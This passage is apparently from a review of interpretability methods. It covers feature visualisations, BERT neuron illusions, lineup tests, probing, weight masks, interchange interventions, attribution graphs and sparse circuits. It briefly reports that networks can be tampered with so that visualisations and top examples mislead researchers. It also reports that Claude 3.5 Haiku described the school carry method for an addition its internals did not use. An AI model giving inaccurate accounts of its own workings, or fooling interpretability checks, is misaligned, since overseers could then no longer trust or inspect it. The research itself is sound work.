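The first term is 0 on a natural image, so A behaves like F, and the second term is 0 on a synthetic image, so A behaves like D. The feature visualisation of A therefore shows a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in every real photograph. Making this change throughout the last layer of an image classifier reduced its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

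That result required tampering with the network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary one. They compared the network's activations for a synthetic image, such as one of a cat, with its activations for real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for the synthetic cat were about as unlike those for real cats as the activations for photographs of other things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. They conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

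Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for very broad classes of functions, including neural networks, knowing a function's extremes isn't enough to predict its other values. For example, x and x¹⁰⁰ have the same lowest and highest points between 0 and 1, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.00003. The researchers recommend using feature visualisations to suggest ideas, not to confirm them, and always combining the visualisations with real examples.

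Real examples can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Among Quora questions, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were historical statements that began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag. A researcher who saw only one of these datasets would have had a clear but wrong idea of the neuron's role.

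To see how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets furthest along a random direction, and 14% of randomly chosen sets. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, which is why the pattern changes from one collection to the next.

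Some patterns did appear in all four collections tested. For 1.9% of neuron–word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common in every collection as the activation increased. In any single collection, this was true of between 23% and 30% of pairs.

Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2024 result that someone can manipulate a network so that its most activating real examples also mislead. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that even interventions can create illusions, because changing activations along a chosen direction may switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how the experiments trained and evaluated the interventions.

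### What the viewer contributes

Some of the patterns people see in a picture come from the viewer. In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, six annotators reported patterns at very different rates, from 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences to 40 patterns in 25 sets. They judged different sets, which may explain part of the gap. But even when two annotators judged the same set of random sentences, they disagreed 38% of the time about whether it contained a pattern.

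In *Graphical inference for infovis*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) call the tendency to see patterns in noise apophenia. They illustrate it with nine histograms that supposedly show how accurately 500 people performed nine tasks, but which come from a simulation where every level of accuracy was equally likely. Readers can still easily find a story in them, such as a peak around 70% in one task.

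Connectivity graphs can also mislead because people tend to see points that are close together as a group. In an ordinary network, such groups may reflect only the arbitrary order of the neurons. A viewer who already knows the function graph also knows which groups to look for. A researcher who tries 20 layouts and publishes the tidiest makes the same error as in the salmon analysis, because each layout is another chance to find a pattern.

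### Picking the real plot from a lineup

*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposes a lineup test to check what people see in a plot. A program makes 19 decoy plots from a null model, a process that lacks the structure in question. It places the real plot among them at random, and a viewer picks the plot that looks most different. If the real data also lack the structure, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot.

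More viewers make the test stronger. If five viewers guess independently, the probability that three or more of them pick the real plot is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

Independence is a strong assumption here. If all five viewers see the same 20 plots and one happens to look odd, they may all choose it, and it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the real one. Giving each viewer new decoys reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the real plot stays the same.

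The viewers must not have seen the real plot before, since they might recognise it. This normally rules out the person who trained the network. Viewers don't need to know what kind of pattern to look for, which is an advantage over a score such as Q. Buja and colleagues suggest asking them to explain their choice, so that the researcher learns which feature stood out.

A viewer may fail to pick the real plot even when the structure is present, because the structure is too faint to see or because the plot uses the wrong basis, as in the copying network.

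Buja and colleagues also describe a training exercise named after the Rorschach inkblot test. A viewer looks at a series of decoy plots, knowing that the real plot may or may not be among them, and reports any structure they see. The proportion of decoys in which the viewer reports structure measures their tendency to over-interpret.

In one lineup, Wickham and colleagues hide a map of cancer deaths in Texas among maps simulated without any geographical pattern. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013), in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*, compare lineups with conventional tests in a setting where both can be used. The software package nullabor builds 20-plot lineups automatically.

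### Choosing the decoys

A lineup of network drawings can establish different things depending on how the decoys are made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about its numerical test and lists several options, including random weights and random rotations of the activations. The table shows what each kind of decoy could establish in a visual test.

| Decoys | What they share with the real network | What picking the real plot would suggest |
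|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | Architecture | Training changed the picture |
| The trained network with weights shuffled within each layer | Architecture and weight sizes | The arrangement of the weights matters, as well as their sizes |
| The trained network's activations after random rotations | Everything a linear probe could recover | Individual neurons are special |
| Networks trained in the same way on a task without the known parts | Architecture and training method | The task's structure affects the picture |

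Untrained networks may be too easy to tell apart from a trained one. Training often leaves a few weights much larger than the rest, so a viewer could spot the trained network's drawing by its thick lines even if it had no modules. Shuffling the trained weights avoids this because it keeps their sizes. Filan and colleagues, with 50 shuffles, and *Growing Brains*, with 10,000, make the same kind of comparison using a calculated score instead of a viewer.

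Shuffling a network's weights doesn't produce adequate decoys when the training method itself rewards structure. Brain-Inspired Modular Training favours short connections on any task, so its drawings would probably stand out from shuffled ones whether or not they matched the function graph. Networks trained with the same method on an unstructured task would make fairer decoys. All the drawings also need the same layout procedure, because if a program tidied only the real one, viewers could pick it out by its neatness.

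Even a well-designed lineup tests only whether the real picture is unusual. To test for the right decomposition, a researcher could train the decoys on tasks with different groupings, such as x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, and hide the input labels, so that viewers couldn't succeed just by noticing two modules. With the labels restored, viewers could instead try to match each drawing to its function graph.

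### Repeating the training run

A simpler check is to train again with another seed. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) argue in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* that disagreement between seeds is strong evidence against a discovered structure, while agreement is only weak evidence for it.

One study examined networks that predict one time series from others and identify which variables change another variable's effect. For example, temperature might change how nitrogen dioxide affects ozone. In air-quality data from Beijing, the networks ranked temperature first at all four sites. In data on stock market volatility, two training runs with different random seeds ranked the same variable first only 44% of the time.

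The stock markets move together so closely that the data can't determine which of them is responsible. The top variable in each run was almost arbitrary, but it scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the runner-up, so a single run would have looked convincing. The problem was visible only when the runs were compared.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence because the runs use the same data, architecture and training method, so they can all produce the same error. Kuskova and colleagues give the example of an effect that depends on three variables at once. A network that can represent only effects of two variables might learn the same wrong pair in every run.

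To apply this check to network drawings, researchers must first allow for harmless differences, such as neurons in a different order or, as in the copying network, a different basis. If the drawings still differ, that is evidence that the task and training method don't determine the structure, but any one network might still have the structure its drawing shows. If only one of Wen and colleagues' 40 transformers had a stack-like map, the other 39 couldn't show that it wasn't using a stack.

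Their experiments also show that seeds can agree largely because of the researchers' design choices. When they fixed the first layer to pass on only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference between seeds fell from over 2 to 0.24, which they suggest happened because the fixed layer left less room for variation. However, the maps changed when they encoded the same information differently or altered the learning rate, and most still didn't look like a stack. The agreement between seeds therefore wasn't good evidence that the task requires the pattern they shared.

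## What do probing, ablation and other methods establish that pictures cannot?

Suppose a drawing of a network trained on the distance formula suggests that one hidden layer carries I, the sum of the two squared differences. A researcher can test this by predicting I from the layer's activations, by removing the weights that seem to compute part of I, or by copying the activations that seem to carry I from a run on one input into a run on another. These methods test different things, so a network can pass one test and fail the others.

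### Probing

When a probe predicts I well from a layer's activations, the layer contains enough information for that kind of probe to work out I.

The kind of probe matters a great deal. Suppose a researcher applies a probe to the four inputs themselves, before the network has computed anything. A linear probe, which can only weight its inputs and add them up, gets an R² of 0, because I grows when x₁ and x₂ move apart in either direction. A probe that can also multiply inputs gets an R² of 1, because

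I = x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂² + x₃² − 2x₃x₄ + x₄²

Probing the network's output can mislead too. Since I = y², a probe that can square numbers will recover I from the output of any accurate network, including one that finds the distance without computing I first. The most informative result is for a linear probe to fail on the inputs but succeed on a hidden layer, and to do better there than in a network with random weights. This suggests that the network has learned to do the squaring by that layer.

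Researchers have long argued about how powerful a probe should be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) list several proposals, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, and say the debate was never settled. No probe, however powerful, can show that the network uses I.

### Removing the weights for one sub-task

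Liu and colleagues could switch off whole branches of their modular addition network because the drawing showed where the branches were. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) find the relevant weights without a drawing in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They freeze a trained network and train a mask that assigns 1 to each weight to keep and 0 to each weight to remove. At first, every weight has a 90% chance of being kept. Training then rewards good performance on one sub-task and penalises keeping weights. Inverting the finished mask removes the weights that the sub-task needs and keeps the others.

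Masking weights can separate parts that share neurons. In the copying network from the previous section, both hidden neurons mix x₁ and x₂, and switching off either one damages both outputs. However, only four of the eight weights are needed to take x₁ to y₁, the two leaving x₁ and the two entering y₁. Removing these weights makes y₁ zero and leaves y₂ exactly right.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The pairs had separate inputs and outputs, and the dense network received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both sums. With only the weights needed for a + b, it got 100% of those sums right but only 1% of the c + d sums, which is chance level. With those weights removed, it got 20% of the a + b sums and 94% of the c + d sums right. The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets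 of weights. A recurrent network separated the sums more cleanly, scoring 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d when the weights needed for a + b were removed.

In another experiment by Csordás and colleagues, a network learned both addition and multiplication using the same inputs and outputs, with an extra input to select the operation. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation and selected the other, the dense network tended to perform the operation whose weights remained. They conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are similar.

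They also trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, using all kinds of commands. They then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" never appeared with other words. The subset still contained every rule for combining commands, but the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump". In a recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. This suggests that the network had learned separate patterns for some combinations instead of one reusable rule.

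In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to look for sub-functions within a single task. In one version, a network saw four images, each with two shapes. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it. The network had to pick the image that broke this rule.

Once the network was trained, the researchers trained a mask over its weights to find the odd image out using only the "inside" condition. They tested the masked network on examples where the odd image broke only the "inside" condition and on examples where it broke only the "touching" condition. If the network checks the two conditions separately, the weights kept by the mask should do better on the "inside" examples, and the remaining weights should do better on the "touching" examples.

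The tests covered two types of image network and a small language model that judged grammar. The weights kept by the mask did significantly better on their own sub-function in all 16 combinations of network type, task and sub-function. Removing those weights gave statistically significant results in only eight.

The removal test matters more, because training a mask can create the sub-function it is supposed to find. Masks trained on networks with random weights also produced subnetworks that could do the chosen sub-function, but removing those subnetworks did not leave the other sub-function intact. For ResNet50, an image network, three of the six results from trained networks did not differ significantly from the random-weight results.

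The procedure may also exaggerate the other three. For each trained network and sub-function, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of mask settings and kept the one that best separated the sub-functions in the removal test on validation data. They reused these settings for the random networks instead of running a separate search. The method also requires a lot of computation, with the full search taking about 2,448 GPU hours.

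For the distance formula, a researcher could train a mask on inputs where x₃ = x₄, so that the answer is simply |x₁ − x₂|. Inverting the mask, which removes the weights it keeps, should ideally leave a network that can still compute |x₃ − x₄|, but it would also remove the weights that add a and b and take the square root, which both answers need. Csordás and colleagues note that inverting a mask works only when two functions use separate weights. The method therefore suits parts that work in parallel, such as a and b, better than steps that follow one another, such as I and the square root.

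### Swapping one quantity between inputs

The activation swaps described earlier, known as interchange interventions, can test an intermediate step of a computation. The table shows what the function graph predicts when a researcher copies the value of *a*, the first of the two squares that add up to *I*, from a source run into a base run.

| Run | Inputs | a | b | I | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
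| Base | 0.6, 0, 0.8, 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 0.75, −0.75, 0.2, 0 | 2.25 | 0.04 | 2.29 | 1.51 |
| Base with a from the source | 0.6, 0, 0.8, 0 | 2.25 | 0.64 | 2.89 | 1.7 |

Only an output of 1.7 fits the function graph. If the output stays at 1, the copied activations don't affect it. If it changes to 1.51, they probably carry b as well as a. One swap could match by luck, so researchers try many. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

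A network that carries |x₁ − x₂| instead of its square would also give 1.7, because each quantity determines the other. Setting the activation halfway between its base and source values could distinguish the two cases. The output should be about 1.39 if the activation is proportional to the square, and about 1.32 if it is proportional to the absolute difference.

Geiger and colleagues use the same idea to define when a network implements an algorithm. In the simplest case, each quantity in the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and a rule translates their activations into the quantity's value. A researcher can then change the network and translate the result, or translate first and make the corresponding change in the algorithm. If both routes always give the same result, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

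Since trained networks often spread a quantity over several neurons, Geiger and colleagues allow the researcher to rotate the activations first. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes AND:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

Inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and a positive output means true. For the inputs 0 and 1, the output is −1.2, which means false. Changing x₁ to 1 should make the output true. If h₁ carried x₁, copying h₁ from a run on 1 and 1 would have the same effect. But h₁ is 0.6 in that run, so the output becomes 0.6 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still false.

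Rotating the activations by 20° separates x₁ from x₂. Copying only the x₁ coordinate then gives h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 1.28, so the output is 0.08, which counts as true. In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a rotation for which the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

### When the mapping does the work

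A learned mapping between a network and an algorithm could perform the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible mapping is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for any given output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

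For the distance formula, such a mapping could recover the inputs from a layer's activations, compute I itself, and output the result as one of the layer's coordinates. After a swap, it could compute the right answer and set the activations so that the later layers produce it. Every swap would succeed, even if the network computed the distance in some other way.

Sutter and colleagues showed in experiments that a flexible mapping can match an algorithm to a network that has not learned the task. They used small reversible neural networks as mappings. On the task of comparing two pairs of items, a flexible mapping achieved over 80% interchange accuracy with an untrained network. They also studied language models that had to work out who receives something, such as Juana when she and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away. The mappings reached 100% accuracy with untrained models, and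 could also match the algorithm to trained models that were too small to learn the task.

One reply is that a genuine match should generalise. The proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. A mapping they tested had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false matches, although their mappings did work on new examples that resembled the training data.

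Another reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues hold that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on which mappings are allowed. They noted in 2025 that nobody had found a quantity in a large pretrained language model that required a nonlinear mapping, although researchers had found some in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues found in their experiments that linear mappings succeeded only as the language model learned the task, which makes such mappings look more trustworthy. But they could not give a formal reason for preferring linear mappings.

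Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can also produce false matches. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing weights. This neuron's activation, u, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The activation along another direction, v, makes the next verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. For both "the man" and "the woman", v is −0.5.

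A 45° rotation creates the coordinate p = (u + v)/√2. Copying p from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both u and v by 1. This brings v to 0.5, so the model continues with a plural verb. The swap suggests that the model uses plural verbs for women, although it never does so in normal operation and no part of it uses the gender neuron.

The researchers found a similar problem with a much more plausible hypothesis, that the language model Llama 3.1 8B records whether the units digits carry a 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not make such swaps work reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could.

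However, removing the two dimensions that the mapping had picked out reduced the model's accuracy on addition only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions to add, but it isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

In this case, a plot revealed more directly a false match that the swaps had missed. The researchers moved activations across the plane formed by the two dimensions and coloured each point by its effect on the output. For a genuine feature, whether a subject is singular or plural, the original inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. For the supposed carry feature, inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other.

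Sutter and colleagues distinguish this problem from the earlier dispute over dormant pathways, in which Wu and colleagues defended swapping. They argue that the match here is false because the mapping combines two directions that have no causal connection in the model.

### Known mechanisms and circuit discovery

Researchers can test these methods on networks from Tracr and InterpBench, whose mechanisms are known. Tracr translates a program into transformer weights, but these weights look quite unlike a trained network's. InterpBench produces more realistic weights by training a network to behave like a chosen algorithm, even when intermediate values are swapped between inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this kind of training. InterpBench also trains the parts outside the intended mechanism to have no effect on the output.

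Networks whose true circuit is known are especially useful for testing circuit discovery, which searches for a small set of neurons or connections that can do a given task. One well-known method, ACDC, goes through the connections one at a time, replaces the value each one carries with a value from a different input, and discards the connection if the output barely changes. Researchers can then count how many of the true connections the method found and how many false ones it added.

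The balance between these errors depends on how large a change in the output counts as important. Researchers therefore try many thresholds and plot the share of true connections found against the share of false ones included. The area under this curve is 1 for a method that ranks every true connection above every false one, and about 0.5 for random guessing. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues reported that their method, ACDC, could recover the circuits of two small programs that Tracr had compiled into networks. This result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to trained networks, which have many weak connections that compiled ones lack.

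If circuit discovery recovered all seven edges of the distance graph, it would show which connections matter, but a researcher would still need a probe or a swap to show that the quantity passing through them is I.

Visibly modular networks might make circuits easier to find. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested this with networks that recognise handwritten digits. One search looked for neurons that detect closed loops, and another looked for neurons that detect straight lines. The loop search used pairs of digits such as 3 and 8. It copied one neuron's activation at a time from a run on an 8 into a run on a 3, and selected the neurons that brought the outputs closest together.

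The table compares each circuit's raw output scores with the full network's. Sparsity is the proportion of the network that the circuit leaves out.

| Training method | Gap, loops | Gap, lines | Sparsity, loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Inspired Modular Training | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.986 |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 0.955 |
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 0.864 |

The L1 penalty accounts for most of the improvement over the network with no penalty. For straight lines, the modular network's advantage over L1 alone is well within the margin of error. The gaps are also hard to compare between networks, because penalties shrink weights and may shrink all the output scores. The loop circuits were similarly accurate, at 97.0% for the modular network and 96.1% for L1 alone. The searches were only about 2% faster in the modular network than in the one with no penalty.

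A more basic limitation is that nobody knows whether these networks contain loop or line detectors. Nainani assumed they should, because loops and lines help people tell digits apart. The results suggest that sparse, modular networks have small circuits that preserve their outputs, but don't show that these circuits match the true decomposition. Running the same comparison on tasks with known function graphs would test that.

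### Splitting the weights themselves

A mask keeps or removes each weight as a whole, so it can't separate two mechanisms that share a weight. Suppose the copying network has an extra layer that passes h₁ and h₂ on unchanged. That layer has weights of 1 from each neuron to its copy and 0 elsewhere. Both nonzero weights are needed to copy x₁, and both are needed to copy x₂. Removing the weights for one input would therefore destroy the other output too. But the layer's weight matrix is also the sum of two simpler ones:

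| Connection | Total weight | Part for x₁ | Part for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ to its copy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h₂ to its copy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h₁ to the copy of h₂ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| h₂ to the copy of h₁ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Subtracting the x₁ part sets y₁ to 0 and leaves y₂ exactly right. The separation involves weights of 0, which a connectivity graph wouldn't show.

Parameter decomposition searches for such parts automatically. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced one version, which learns a set of components that must add up to the original weights. A few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any single input, and each component should be as simple as possible. The researcher doesn't have to name the sub-tasks in advance, but does have to work out afterwards what each component does.

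Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models with known parts. It recovered the separate features in a model that represented more features than it had hidden neurons, and identified mechanisms spread across layers. However, it took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems and recovered the known parts more accurately. It predicts which components are needed for each input, then randomly weakens or removes the others to check that the output stays the same.

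The distance formula would be a harder test for parameter decomposition, which separates components mainly by finding inputs that need one but not another. Nearly every input needs a, b, I and the square root. Inputs with x₁ = x₂ don't need a, but they are very rare in random data. The preference for simple components might still split the network, but the pieces would not be guaranteed to match the function graph. Parameter decomposition is therefore more promising for tasks where different inputs use different parts.

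### The methods compared

| Method | What a match shows | Cost | Prior hypothesis needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Weights or activations look as the decomposition predicts | Low for small networks | Not to make the picture, but usually to interpret it | The layout or basis hides structure or suggests structure that isn't there |
| Probing | A layer contains enough information to recover a quantity | Low | The quantity | The probe computes the quantity itself, or the network doesn't use it |
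| Weight masks and ablation | Removing some weights harms one sub-task and spares another | Moderate to high, with a training run for each mask | The sub-task | The mask creates a sub-function, or the parts share weights |
| Interchange interventions | Changing a quantity affects the output as the function graph predicts | Moderate, higher if the mapping is learned | The quantity and its effect on the output | A flexible mapping produces a false match |
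| Circuit discovery | A small part of the network is enough for the task | Moderate to high, with many runs of the network | The task and suitable inputs to compare | The circuit doesn't show what its parts compute, and other circuits may work equally well |
| Parameter decomposition | A few weight components are enough for each input | High | None, but someone must interpret the components | Parts that are always used together may not be separated |

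## What can be checked in large models, where the decomposition is unknown?

Large language models are harder to check visually than small networks. They have far too many neurons and weights to draw, and for most of what they do, such as answering a question about history, there is no agreed decomposition to compare a drawing with.

The first obstacle is that plots of a network's weights become hard to read, even in fairly small networks. In *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to apply lookup tables one after another. If table t1 turns 001 into 110 and table t2 turns 110 into 001, applying t1 and then t2 to 001 should give 001. Some of the networks were also guided during training on which part of the input to attend to at each step. The researchers plotted the weights as heat maps but found the maps of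 larger layers hard to interpret, so they drew connectivity graphs with only the strongest 1% of weights. Even then, the graph of a matrix connecting 512 neurons to 512 others would have about 2,600 lines, since the matrix has 262,144 weights.

The guided networks' graphs had a few strongly connected neurons, while the ordinary networks' graphs looked more cluttered. Probes needed only two neurons to identify the current table with 98% accuracy in the guided networks, but 35 on average to reach 93% in the ordinary ones. Baan and colleagues knew what to probe for because the task consisted of tables, but most of a language model's behaviour has no such list of parts.

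### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic make the drawing manageable by replacing part of the model with something more readable and showing only what matters for one prompt. They call the result an attribution graph.

The substitute model replaces the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, with a much larger set of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, is trained to reproduce the original outputs with few features active at once. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers label the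 features by looking at text that activates them.

The substitute is not accurate enough to replace the model on its own. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the substitute's top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident. Barez and colleagues still cite the 50% figure in their 2026 survey.

To draw a graph for a prompt, the researchers therefore correct the substitute model so that its output on that prompt exactly matches the original's. They add an error term at each layer and position for whatever the features miss, and they keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error terms absorb everything the transcoder fails to capture, so the exact match is not evidence that the features are right.

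With these corrections, the input to each feature is a sum, and each edge in the graph is one term of that sum. An edge's size is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the weight between the two features. A single graph for all prompts would be much harder to read, because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them.

The graph for even one short prompt can have millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges that influence the output least. For one prompt about an acronym, the lightest pruning left 236 nodes and the heaviest left 27. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles to make the simple diagrams they publish.

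### How much of the computation the features cover

Two scores measure how much of a graph the features account for. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error terms.

Suppose a graph is a chain of three steps, and an error term supplies 10% of the input at each step. Its completeness is 0.9, but its replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Pruned nodes also count as errors. In the acronym example, the 27-node graph was easier to read than the 236-node graph, but its completeness was 0.58 rather than 0.87.

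*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. For a larger model, Qwen3-8B, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports completeness of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62, averaged over 100 prompts. That replacement score means that nearly two fifths of the influence on the output comes from terms nobody can interpret. The transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* can use more features in the layers that are hardest to reproduce. It scored higher than three alternatives but still missed 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

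A high score also doesn't guarantee that the graph contains the right steps. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested a transcoder on a network they built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them.

The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, so it would need no error terms and both scores would be 1. But none of its second-layer features were ever active. Four first-layer features, one for each combination of inputs that makes the answer true, wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on this transcoder would leave out the step from the XORs to the answer.

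The penalty that keeps few features active encourages this shortcut. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to another layer adds very little to the penalty, while activating a separate feature in a later layer adds more. Lange and colleagues found indirect signs of the same problem in GPT-2. The transcoder's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, an imbalance that disappeared when each feature could write only to its own layer. They couldn't confirm that the graphs skipped steps in GPT-2, because nobody knows the model's true steps.

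### Adding 36 and 59

Two-digit addition allows a closer check, because researchers can plot a feature's activation for all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. Like the activation maps of picture-drawing networks, these plots describe a feature completely within that range. Diagonal stripes mean the feature responds to particular sums, and a regular grid can mean it responds to particular last digits. Ameisen and colleagues used the plots to correct some of their mistakes. From text examples alone, they had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 paired with one ending in 9.

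*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92. Another path combines the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph doesn't match that description, so asking the model isn't a reliable way to learn which decomposition it uses.

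Arithmetic does predict one property of the graph, an intermediate step between the two numbers and any feature that responds to their sum. Suppose a feature received its input directly from the two numbers and responded to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because both sums are 5. Each number contributes separately to the feature's input, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, and the feature would respond to a wrong sum. In the graph, features for particular pairings, such as 6 with 9, provide the intermediate step.

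Ameisen and colleagues also tested the paths by reversing the sign of feature activations in Haiku itself. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of the sum mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results are stronger evidence that two separate paths exist than they are for an exact account of either path.

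The graph doesn't explain how the model selected which digits to bring together at the equals sign, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. This omission is more serious in other tasks. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features for the letter B but didn't show how the model had chosen 1945. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

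### Models with few enough weights to draw

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, which have few enough nonzero weights that researchers can draw whole circuits for simple tasks and check them by ablation, without a substitute model. These transformers need far more computation than dense models and are difficult to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

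A small circuit can still be hard to find without knowing the task. The circuit for closing quotation marks uses nine of the 41 edges connected to its main components, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work it out without examples of the task. The circuit for counting how deeply a list is nested has only seven nodes and four edges, but 283 edges connect its components to the rest of the model, and they think it would be difficult to trace without examples. They interpreted circuits by hand for three of their 20 tasks, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each.

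*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) tests this approach on new models and tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, as Gao and colleagues had found. But the search for circuits could produce ones with behaviour the model didn't have. One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In a nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.

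Circuits could also get the right answer by a different rule from the full model's. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", a model can choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by picking the opposite gender to the second. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, where both rules give the right pronoun. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must usually have matched the first name. The search succeeded on the original sentences in 77 of 100 runs, but many of the resulting circuits almost always failed on the same-gender sentences.

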